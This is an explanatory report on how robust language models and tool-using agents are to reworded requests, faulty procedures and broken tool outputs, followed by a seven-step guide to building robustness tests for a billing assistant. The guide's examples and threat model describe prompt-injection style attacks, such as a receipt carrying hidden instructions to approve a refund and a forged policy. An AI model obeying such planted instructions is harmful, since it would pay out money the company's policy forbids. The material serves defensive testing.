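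Models with very high accuracy still answered some reworded questions inconsistently. GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent on both math benchmarks that Faghih and colleagues used, but it got some versions right and others wrong for 15 percent of the GSM8K questions and 8 percent of the MATH-500 questions. The GSM8K figure may be too high because some paraphrases may have changed the problem. That could also explain why all the models that scored above 90 percent on GSM8K lost roughly 4 to 6 points on the paraphrases. Human checkers agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the paraphrase pairs asked exactly the same thing. If 4 percent of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 18 percent of questions would have at least one faulty version. However, Faghih and colleagues' conclusions didn't change when they repeated the validation with several stricter judges.

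Further training can also raise a model's accuracy while making it less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared the basic version of Gemma 4 12B with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Accuracy on MMLU was 58.5 percent for the basic version and 78.5 percent for the further-trained one. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the questions, the average change per question was 6.7 points for the basic version and 8.4 for the further-trained one. On the tenth of questions affected most, the drops were 24.5 and 40.7 points. The further-trained version had more correct answers to lose, which may explain part of the increase, but its 20-point gain in accuracy did not make it more robust to irrelevant text.

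### Consistently wrong

A model can be consistent without being correct. If it gives the same wrong answer in all 24 configurations, it is perfectly consistent on that item. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of the 14 models, at 4 percent, but the highest robustness score, at 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score, at 47 percent, and a robustness score of 0.59. The FinQA correlation between score and robustness is −0.11 across all 14 models, but without Llama 3.1 8B it is 0.61, a moderate relationship.

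The same model was also very stable on SimpleQA, where it answered 0.9 percent of the questions correctly and had mixed results on only 4 percent. It declined to answer about 95 percent. Declining may be the right response to an obscure question, but this kind of stability doesn't help a company that needs the answers.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer consistent mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked it each one 15 more times with some randomness. They called a mistake self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the first. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, mistakes that varied between attempts became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent mistakes stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The wording of each question stayed the same,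 so the experiment measures stability under repetition rather than rewording.

A model can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded, so agreement between its answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to 6, and varies on the other 4. A program that asks each question in several ways and accepts only unanimous answers will flag the 4 and accept 96, of which 6 are wrong. If a better model always gets those 4 right but keeps the 6 mistakes, the program flags nothing and still accepts 6 wrong answers.

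A second model is more likely to expose self-consistent mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistakes on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent ones. When the correct answers are known, the simplest safeguard is to report worst-case accuracy across the wordings, as Faghih and colleagues do, because a consistent mistake can't raise that figure.

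### Where high accuracy is enough

The 2026 paper acknowledges that its evidence covers only light rewording and similar mild changes, with no attacks, tool use or closed models. The paraphrase tests on GPT-4.1 and other closed models provide some of the missing evidence on closed models. The claim still does not cover attacks or tool use, and some agents with near-perfect clean scores fail when their tools fail.

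Within those limits, high accuracy on a task is good evidence that a model will be stable when users lightly reword that task. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points, and that the most accurate models generally had the fewest mixed results. If a company sorts film reviews with a model that is 97 percent accurate, a large paraphrase study would probably be a poor use of money.

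A short check is still worthwhile when two models are close or particular answers matter. If a model averages 98 percent accuracy over five wordings of each question, then by the formula, it gets at least 90 percent of the questions right under every wording. A bank that can't accept changed answers on up to one question in ten needs the results for each question.

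## Agents that use tools: different tasks expose different weaknesses

An *agent* is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing one action at a time, such as searching a database or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out each action, and the model reads the result before choosing the next. Most actions go through *tools*, which are software with a description of what they do and what inputs they accept. Because an agent takes actions while it works, some of its mistakes can't be undone. If a customer-service agent relies on an outdated refund policy, the company may have paid the refund before anyone notices.

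An agent has more sources of information than a model that answers a single question, and any of them can be faulty. The user may leave something out of the request, and the written procedures may be out of date. Notes from an earlier conversation may contain a mistake. A tool may not match its description, or it may return stale data or nothing.

### Twelve ways to disturb a task

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from seven providers by perturbing four of these sources, one at a time. Each perturbation removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or inserts something false, which makes 12 types in total. The paper illustrates them with a programming task.

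| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Omits how long to keep cached data | Adds an earlier, unrelated request | Names the wrong branch of the code |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say to merge before testing |
| Earlier conversation | Omits the error report needed for the diagnosis | Adds talk about another project | Links a setting to the wrong module |
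| Tool description | Hides a required input | Lists several names for one operation | Calls the tool "search-code" when its real name is "search_code" |

A language model made the changes, and another checked that the goal was the same and that the agent could still reach it. If the missing information was essential, a simulated user supplied it when the agent asked.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has professional work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in everyday software and scores each as pass or fail. Each model did 25 tasks from each benchmark, once clean and once under each of the 12 perturbation types, for a total of 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

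| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
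| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

Every model lost points on both benchmarks, but the ranking changed much more on APEX-Agents than on the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents but fell to seventh of ten under perturbation. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied at 64.0 on clean tasks but scored 54.1 and 36.4 on perturbed ones. Spearman's rho between the clean and perturbed rankings, calculated from the table, is 0.65.

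On Toolathlon, rho is 0.98, and no two models swapped places. Rho is below 1 only because some models tied in one ranking but not the other. A buyer who chose by clean score would have picked GPT-5.6-Sol, which also had the highest perturbed score.

For APEX-Agents, the same buyer would have picked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which led GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.5 points on clean tasks but trailed it by 33.6 points on perturbed ones. GPT-5.6-Sol is the better choice if more than about 7 percent of tasks contain errors like these.

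Relative degradation would again be a poor way to choose a model. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5 percent of its clean score on APEX-Agents, less than any other model, but it had the lowest clean score and came eighth under perturbation. Relative degradation on one benchmark is also almost uncorrelated with relative degradation on the other (rho = 0.05).

### How much 25 tasks can show

With 25 tasks, a score of 88 percent has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 25), or 6.5 points. Partial credit can make the true standard error somewhat smaller. The top four models on clean APEX-Agents tasks are only seven points apart, so another 25 tasks could easily have changed their order. It isn't clear that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of them even on clean tasks.

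Chance is a much less plausible explanation for its 41-point fall. The perturbed score averages 300 runs, but these are 12 versions of each of the same 25 tasks. The score's standard error would be about 3 points if all the runs were independent, and about 10 if all versions of a task always had the same outcome. Even in the second case, the standard error of the fall would be about 12 points, less than a third of the fall.

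The 17.7-point gap between Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max under perturbation is less certain. It is between 1.3 and 4.4 standard errors, depending on how similar the results are across versions of a task.

The paper's failure counts leave the cause of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop on APEX-Agents unclear. Xu and colleagues inspected every case where the model succeeded on a clean task and failed on a perturbed version. They counted 20 on Toolathlon, which fits a drop of 6.6 points over 300 runs. They counted only 10 on APEX-Agents, where a drop of 41 points over 300 runs amounts to 123 lost tasks. Partial credit could explain the difference, but then most of the drop would come from work that got worse without failing outright.

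The change in the APEX-Agents ranking depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without it, rho rises from 0.65 to 0.88. The order of the other nine models still changed, but the top three stayed in the same order.

The stable ranking on Toolathlon needs some caution too. Each task is worth four points, so many neighboring models are tied or separated by a single task. The researchers kept only tasks for which every run finished within their computing budget, so the 25 tasks are not a random sample of Toolathlon's 79. The clean and perturbed rankings both use these 25 tasks. The 0.98 therefore shows that the perturbations barely reordered the models on them, but the ranking could differ on other tasks.

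### Which errors did the most damage

Xu and colleagues had separate scores for each perturbation type on both benchmarks for five of the models. On APEX-Agents, errors in the procedures hurt performance more than errors in the other three sources, and redundant information hurt it more than missing or false information. Several combinations of source and error type were about equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far more harmful than any other combination.

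Given these two results, a consulting firm whose work resembles APEX-Agents would gain most from removing obsolete instructions from its procedures. A company whose tasks resemble Toolathlon would gain more from a request form with required fields, or from an agent that asks for missing information.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the source of an error matters more than its type, but their evidence is weak. They measured how far pairs of perturbations harmed the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for perturbations from the same source, 0.37 for those of the same type, and 0.39 for those with neither in common. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the first two figures runs from 0.00 to 0.15. All three correlations are moderate, so a model's losses from faulty procedures only weakly predict its losses from a faulty tool description.

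One of the APEX-Agents failures shows how an agent can go wrong even when the right information is within reach. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. Companies are often valued at a multiple of their yearly earnings, and this buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings but is paying only 4.5 times for a company that earns $466 million. The added value is therefore

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million.

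The perturbation removed the figure 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and the simulated user would have supplied it on request. The agent didn't open the deck or ask the user. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition.

In 27 of the 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent's written reasoning contained no hint that anything might be wrong. In two others, the agent briefly expressed doubt, and in the last, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer. Because these are all failures of one model, they can't show how often agents notice an error and recover, but they do show that a company can't count on the agent to report bad inputs.

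General capability did not reliably predict robustness either. Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative drop in performance with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. More capable models tended to lose less, but the rank correlations, recalculated from the published scores, are only about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet one lost 4.4 percent of its APEX-Agents score and the other lost 46.6 percent.

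Clean scores on the same benchmark predicted the perturbed scores better than the index did. Their rank correlation with the perturbed scores was 0.65 on APEX-Agents and 0.98 on Toolathlon, compared with 0.40 and 0.53 for the index. A buyer who can't run a perturbation test should at least run a clean test on the company's own tasks.

### The cost of recovering

An agent that reaches the right result despite an error may use many more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73 percent more tokens on average when perturbed. When failed runs are included, it achieved 44 percent fewer successes per million tokens, so each success took about 1.8 times as many tokens.

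The median successful run cost almost the same as before. The extra cost came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating steps without making progress, such as guessing at a tool's input format. A company that budgets from a typical run would therefore underestimate its bill. Limiting the tokens per task would contain the cost but also stop some runs that would eventually have succeeded, so the company should test accuracy with the limit in place.

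Successful runs were most expensive when there were errors in the tool descriptions. Among these errors, a false description seemed to do more harm than a missing tool. The success rate fell by 21.1 points when a tool's description was rewritten, compared with 5.3 when a tool was removed and 4.3 when a fake one was added. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because they represent net losses of four runs out of 19, one out of 19 and one out of 23, respectively. A plausible reason for the difference is that calling a missing tool produces an error message, whereas a tool with a false description still runs, and the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood what the tool does.

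### Near-perfect clean scores and disturbed tool outputs

The perturbations in that study changed the agent's information about its tools but not the data the tools returned. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested both kinds of change, on much simpler tasks that need only one tool call. In one task, the user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo, "not just the time." The model has to choose the route tool over the similar travel-time tool, fill in the start, destination and means of transport, and report the route.

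Seven models did 48 tasks under 14 perturbation types, each at three severities. The types form four groups:

- Tool names and descriptions: the tool has an obscure name, or resembles another tool more closely.
- User's request: the wording is indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory.
- Tool outputs: the returned data have renamed fields, gaps, stale values or competing answers.
- Execution: the tool times out, returns a mixture of old and new fragments, or gives an unclear error message.

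The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. The overall figure is the average of the four groups.

| Model | Clean | Overall, perturbed | Tool names and descriptions | User's request | Tool outputs | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 74.9 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 71.2 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
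| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 70.6 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 69.2 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7 | 66.9 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 |
| Average | 97.9 | 70.8 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 45.5 | 68.8 |

These models had mastered the clean tasks, and they remained largely stable when only the tools' names and descriptions changed. But when the tool outputs were faulty, their average success fell from 97.9 to 45.5 percent, so mastering the clean tasks did not make them robust to bad data.

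The overall ranking changed little, with a rho of 0.85 between clean and perturbed scores. However, clean scores can't separate the three models that had perfect ones, and these models ranged from 38.0 to 56.8 percent when tool outputs were disturbed. The order also depended on the type of perturbation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came second when tool names and descriptions changed, but last when tool outputs did. It got only 75 percent of the tool-output tasks right even with clean outputs, so the perturbations explain only part of its errors.

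Some of the perturbed tasks may have been impossible. The hardest perturbation type removed evidence from the tool's output, and the models succeeded only 14.2 percent of the time. A human annotator judged whether 60 of these outputs still allowed at least a partial answer. All of the mild cases did, along with 70 percent of the medium ones and 35 percent of the severe ones. As with the medical questions without their pictures, a model should get credit for saying the answer is missing, but this test counts that as a failure.

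Tool outputs remain the weakest point even without the missing-evidence cases. Excluding them raises the group's average success from 45.5 to about 56 percent, still well below the 68.8 percent for execution problems. Severity matters more, with success across all four groups falling from 86.9 percent under mild perturbations to 72.4 percent under medium ones and 49.1 percent under severe ones. The overall scores weight the three levels equally, so a company that mostly sees mild errors should expect better results than the table shows.

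Real tasks can also contain more than one error. Zheng and colleagues combined five pairs of perturbation types and found that success averaged 44.8 percent at medium severity and 20.0 percent at high severity. They stress that this is below the score for the more harmful perturbation of each pair alone (62.1 and 29.2 percent), but some drop is expected because two errors give an agent two chances to fail. If the two errors acted independently, multiplying the average scores for each pair's members would give roughly 55 and 21 percent. The combined errors therefore did more harm than independent errors would at medium severity, and about as much at high severity.

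Some failures were easy to fix. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks when the tools had obscure names, and all 30 when each name had a clear alias beside it. Better instructions don't always help. On 30 tasks with perturbed requests, the same model still completed 21 after being told to reason step by step about a tool's inputs, because its mistake was usually choosing the wrong tool.

### Why agents lost little in an airline test

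Princeton's reliability measurements seem to contradict these results. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and dropped the rest because of errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. The researchers also used GAIA, which has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

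The robustness score is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, capped at 100 percent. The table summarizes the scores of 13 agents in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 12 in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*. Both groups come from an earlier set of agents than the 15 in the final paper.

| Perturbation | τ-bench, median (%) | τ-bench, lowest (%) | GAIA, median (%) | GAIA, lowest (%) |
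|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 100 | 81 | 96.5 | 77 |
| Changed data formats | 100 | 72 | 94.5 | 67 |
| Reworded requests | 93 | 74 | 85.5 | 60 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* calls it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but stumble over rewording. The way the test produces faults makes this less surprising. Each tool call has a 20 percent chance of a fault. In the published pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. The share of calls that fail for good is therefore

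0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2 percent.

An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19 percent chance of meeting even one lasting fault. Nine out of ten of these faults are plain errors, such as a timeout or a busy-server message, so the agent can detect the failure. The remaining tenth, about one call in 500, return incomplete, garbled or empty data. In *ToolRobustBench*, every task in the tool-output group had faulty data, often with nothing to mark it as faulty.

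The format changes on τ-bench were also mild and left all the information complete and true. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00 became 2:00 PM. If the agent used a tool's new input names, the software translated them back before running the tool.

Scoring may also explain some of the difference. On τ-bench, an agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state, so a renamed field matters only if it leads to a wrong booking. The single-call test requires the model to report the expected result itself. On that test, models succeeded only 46 percent of the time when the perturbation renamed, reordered or regrouped the fields of a tool's output.

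The τ-bench scores are therefore good evidence that an agent can handle brief outages and new data formats, but not that it can handle an outdated fare or refund policy, which produces no error message. Attacks hidden in the data that a tool returns need a separate threat model.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model kept all of its accuracy under faults and rewording and 92 percent of it under format changes. Its clean accuracy was 79.5 percent, so that loss amounts to fewer than two of the 26 tasks. Like other relative measures, the scores can also make a weak agent look robust. One agent kept all of its accuracy under both faults and rewording, but its clean accuracy was only 32.1 percent.

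An agent's performance can drop moderately even when its clean score is nearly perfect. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested two older models on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and the success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent under perturbation.

Rewording that imitated habits such as typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks limit the damage. An agent that slightly misreads a request to change a flight still has only a few valid actions to choose from, and the customer can correct it during the conversation. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing, open the wrong pages and base the rest of its work on what it finds there.

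## How to design a robustness test for a task

The most damaging perturbations differ by task, so a company can't rely on a general benchmark to find the weaknesses of the system it plans to deploy. It needs a test built around its own task. The seven steps below apply to any kind of model. The running example is a customer-service assistant that answers billing questions and issues refunds, using tools that read account records and move money.

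In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) ask developers to write a *robustness specification*, a list of the conditions under which a model must keep working on a given task. Their list for a pharmacy chatbot includes conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, drug interactions, typos and requests for drugs that don't exist. Of the more than 50 biomedical models they examined, 31 percent had no robustness test at all. The most common evidence of robustness, offered for 33 percent of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which proves little when nobody knows how the datasets differ.

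### 1. Describe the task, its users and the unacceptable failures

The team first writes down what the assistant may do, for whom, and what the correct outcome is in each case, because a perturbation only matters if it can change an outcome somebody cares about.

The task description should include the hard requests. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that many customer-service requests are straightforward, but a meaningful share involve linked goals, fallback instructions, confirmations or changes to company records. For example, the correct outcome of "Refund me, or if you can't, cancel the renewal" is either a refund or a cancellation, depending on the policy.

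The team then names the failures it will not accept. For the billing assistant, these could be paying a refund that the policy forbids, paying the same refund twice, and showing one customer's bill to another. A program should be able to detect each failure, for example by checking whether total refunds for a charge exceed the charge. Otherwise someone has to read every conversation to find the failures.

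### 2. List perturbations from logs, incidents and experts

Logs show what customers type and how often tools fail. Incident reports add rare, expensive events that a sample of logs would probably miss. Experts know about upcoming changes, such as next month's price rise. It also helps to ask people in different roles. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* associates patients mainly with disturbed inputs, and system operators with problems that appear when a model moves to a new setting.

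For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled problems by hand in a large collection of conversations between users and agents, counted them, and chose the types that were both common and damaging as perturbations. Five came from users: ambiguous requests, contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. The other five came from tools, which failed to run or returned incomplete, wrong, misleading or excessive data. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also based its perturbations on failures documented in production.

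The team should report ordinary variation, faults and attacks in separate columns, because different models may do best in each. Wang and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies. Qwen3-Max with reasoning completed 87 percent of clean tasks, 78 percent when customers were confusing and 56 percent when tools were faulty. GPT-5.2 completed 81, 72 and 61 percent, so it led only when tools were faulty. By the break-even formula, GPT-5.2 is the better choice only if more than about 55 percent of tasks involve tool problems this severe. Its five-point lead on those tasks is uncertain, since the test used only a quarter of the benchmark's tasks.

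When it is hard to tell whether a false statement is normal use or an attack, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) suggest classifying it by intent in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*. A wrong fact that comes from a patient's poor memory or a mistake at handover is part of normal use, while one meant to deceive the model is an attack. A customer who misremembers a purchase date and one who lies about it may send identical messages. The assistant should check the account record in both cases, but the company can estimate a stable frequency only for the honest mistake.

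The same review shows how easily testers overlook normal use. Of 33 studies of medical language models, only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly occur in a clinic. Another 19 did not, 15 of them because they depended on deliberate deception. Chang and colleagues recommend testing both plausible scenarios and deliberate attacks, since attacks reveal the worst case but not how a model performs for people who want it to succeed.

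The table gives the billing assistant's tasks and perturbations.

| Task | Correct outcome | Ordinary variation | Fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a charge | States the right item, amount and date | Typos; customer calls a late fee a "penalty" | Database returns last month's invoice | Customer poses as someone else to see their bill |
| State the refund policy | Gives the current rule | Slang; two questions in one message | Search returns an expired policy beside the current one | Customer pastes in a forged policy |
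| Refund a duplicate charge | Pays the exact amount once | Customer gives the wrong date or changes the subject | Refund tool times out after the money has moved | Customer requests the same refund in several chats |
| Decline an ineligible refund | Pays nothing and explains why | Angry or pleading wording | Purchase date is missing from one of two records | Uploaded receipt contains hidden instructions to approve |
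| Cancel a plan and refund unused days | Cancels the right plan and pays the right share | Fallback request; customer misnames the plan | Tool reports cents instead of dollars | Customer claims that a manager has approved a full refund |
| Pass a large refund to staff | Opens a case and pays nothing | Customer leaves out the account number | Handover system is unavailable | Customer splits the claim into amounts below the limit |

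The list of perturbations needs some that are specific to the field. In *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 40 perturbations for medical images are specific to medicine. A team can also leave some perturbations out. According to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a reporting guideline for health economics, robustness checks may matter less when inputs are fully standardized, but authors should explain why they omitted them. For example, a team doesn't need to test misspelled refund amounts if customers pick the amount from a menu. If the team writes that reason down, it will know to add the test if a text box later replaces the menu.

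### 3. Write a threat model for each attack

A customer who uploads a receipt with hidden instructions might have this threat model:

- Goal: obtain a refund that the policy forbids.
- Access: a valid account, any text, and one uploaded file per conversation.
- Effort: up to 20 conversations.
- Knowledge: the public refund policy and the assistant's replies, but not its internal instructions.
- Out of reach: the company's databases and staff accounts.

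The number of attempts a test allows affects the success rate it measures. If an attack has a 2 percent chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 33 percent chance of at least one success, while a test with a single attempt would measure 2 percent.

The access line also determines which data the assistant can trust. If only staff can write account notes, an outside attacker can't hide instructions there. But if the company copies a customer's "delivery comments" into the notes, the test has to include attacks through those comments.

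Researchers often limit an attacker by distance from the original input instead, such as the number of characters changed. Xian and colleagues point out that the resulting examples may not resemble real inputs. Such a limit would be arbitrary for the billing assistant, since a dishonest customer can write whatever they like.

### 4. Set severities and estimate how often each occurs

Severity labels such as "mild" and "strong" mean different things in different tests. In LIBERO-MOR, the robot benchmark from Chen and colleagues, typos corrupt each character of an instruction with a probability of 3, 10 or 24 percent at the three severity levels. The default in the test by Romanou and colleagues works out to about 25 percent, slightly harsher than LIBERO-MOR's strongest level.

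A team can use its own logs to set the perturbation levels. Among messages with typos, it could use the median share of wrong characters as the mild level and the 95th percentile as the medium one. These two levels help estimate accuracy in use. A third level, higher than any in the logs, shows how well the assistant handles messages with more errors than it has received so far.

The frequencies come from the same sources. Suppose staff read 400 randomly chosen conversations and find typos in 60 and an outdated invoice in 2. Typos then affect 15 percent of conversations, give or take 3.5 points. Outdated invoices affect 0.5 percent, but the true share could be from under 0.1 to 1.8 percent. The database's logs would give a better figure for the invoices because they cover every request. Old logs can also be unrepresentative. If customers learned to phone about complicated refunds because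 the previous chatbot handled them badly, its logs will contain too few of them.

A perturbation of a realistic type can still be unrealistically severe. Wang and colleagues took their perturbation types from real conversations, then refined the instructions for generating the perturbations to harm a strong reference agent as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. The average loss across their 24 models, about a fifth of clean performance, is therefore a stress-test result and does not forecast what customers will experience.

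### 5. Build paired tests and check every item

Each perturbed item needs a clean version with the same customer, account and correct outcome. The team should test the whole system it will deploy, including any software that retries failed tool calls. Wang and colleagues found that failed calls hurt performance more than any other tool problem, but Princeton's airline agents were hardly affected by them, partly because the test software retried the calls. The team should also vary when a fault occurs. When Wang and colleagues compared timings, most of the models in the comparison lost more performance from a disturbance in the middle of a task than from one near the beginning or end.

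An assistant that ignores the customer's message altogether would pass any test in which the output should stay the same. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, address this with CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. The tester draws up a grid with language abilities as rows, such as handling negation or the order of events, and three kinds of test as columns:

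- *Minimum functionality tests* are simple cases with known answers.
- *Invariance tests* make a change that should leave the output the same.
- *Directional expectation tests* make a change that should alter the output in a known way.

A misspelled word shouldn't change the billing assistant's decision on a refund, but moving the purchase date outside the refund window should change it from approval to refusal.

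Simple cases can separate models that score similarly on a benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two language models that classify text as positive or negative, BERT and RoBERTa, which had benchmark accuracies of 92.7 and 94.8 percent. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," BERT failed 84.8 percent of the time and RoBERTa 7.2 percent.

Before using a perturbed item, the team has to check that the original answer is still correct and that the assistant can still reach it. Removing a purchase date from the customer's message passes both checks if the date is in the account record. Removing it from the record as well may make it impossible to decide whether to give the refund. People, model judges and automatic validators can all check items, but they make different errors.

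| Checker | Best use | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lost meaning, unrealistic wording | Three experts agreed with each other on 89 percent of judgments about typos and missing, merged or split words |
| Model judge | Screening thousands of items | Matched people on 94 percent of those changes, but gave the same score on only 83 percent of paraphrases |
| Automatic validator | Wrong formats, tool names and amounts | Applies its rules consistently, but can pass a well-formed item that nobody can solve |

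The figures for people and judges come from Romanou and colleagues. The 94 percent agreement is weak evidence that the judge catches broken items, because the judge flagged only 0.2 percent of all its items as broken. If it flagged a similarly small share of the smaller sample that people also checked, nearly all the disagreements were over items that people considered broken, and the true share of broken items could be closer to 6 percent. A tester therefore needs to know how many broken items a judge misses, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

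To measure this, the team can plant items that it has broken on purpose. Romanou and colleagues did something similar with their human annotators, mixing in about 5 percent deliberately bad paraphrases. If r is the share of generated items that are broken, m the share of those that the checker misses, and f the share of good items it wrongly rejects, then

broken share after checking = rm ÷ (rm + (1 − r)(1 − f)).

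With r = 10 percent, m = 30 percent and f = 5 percent, 3.4 percent of the remaining items are broken. If a model would otherwise get 90 percent right, these broken items could lower its score by about 3 points. That is more than paraphrasing lowered the scores of most models in the same study.

The few items the judge flagged had lost words or symbols that the answer depended on. Splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make it unclear how quantities are related. A billing test should therefore protect amounts, dates, account numbers and words like "not" and "before" from random typos.

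Automatic validators avoid a model's misjudgments but have weaknesses of their own. Zheng and colleagues used fixed code to produce their tasks, perturbations and correct answers, but most of the severe missing-data cases that their annotator checked no longer allowed even a partial answer. *AgentRobustBench* makes automatic checking easier by keeping only tasks with exactly one correct tool call. A billing team that did this would leave requests with several good solutions out of its test.

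Xu and colleagues combine their model judge with whatever automatic checks the benchmark provides for the tool's input format and the task itself. The program regenerates any item that fails. A billing team could also have people review a random sample, every item that involves an unacceptable failure, and any item that all the candidates get wrong, since that item may be impossible.

### 6. Choose a scorer that accepts every correct response

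For refunds, the scorer can check the accounts instead of the conversation to see whether the right customer received the right amount exactly once. τ-bench does the same with its airline database.

Questions about bills need a more flexible scorer, because rigid scoring can make a model look sensitive to wording when only the form of its answer has changed. The scorer should accept both "$12.50" and "twelve dollars and fifty cents", and it should accept "I can't find that invoice" when the invoice is missing. When a perturbation removes a fact from the request, the assistant should get credit for asking the customer for it or finding it in the account record.

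An assistant can reach the correct final state and still make a serious mistake along the way. For example, it might refund the right customer but open a stranger's bill first, breaching that person's privacy. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only if every step was valid. This rule excludes lucky results, but it can also fail an assistant that makes a harmless mistake and corrects it. The billing team would do better to score the final state and record forbidden actions separately.

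### 7. Hold some perturbations back

If vendors know every perturbation in the test, they can train their models on those and neglect the rest. The team should therefore keep some types of perturbation secret. For instance, it could tell vendors about timeouts and missing fields but not about expired policies. New examples of a known type aren't enough, since a model trained on swapped letters may do well on new swapped letters and still fail when words are missing. Once a vendor has seen the results for a hidden type, the team needs a new hidden type.

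*Agent-Reflex* (2026) is a research example of this separation. Its developers trained agents on disturbances modeled on real tool failures, then tested them on *AgentNoiseBench*, which they had not consulted when designing the training. Success on that benchmark is better evidence of general robustness than success on more disturbances like those used in training.

The model used to write the test shouldn't be one of the candidates. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose which information to perturb, and it was also one of the ten models they tested. Its relative loss was small on APEX-Agents and about average on Toolathlon. These results don't clearly show that it had an advantage, but using a model outside the tested group would have ruled that out.

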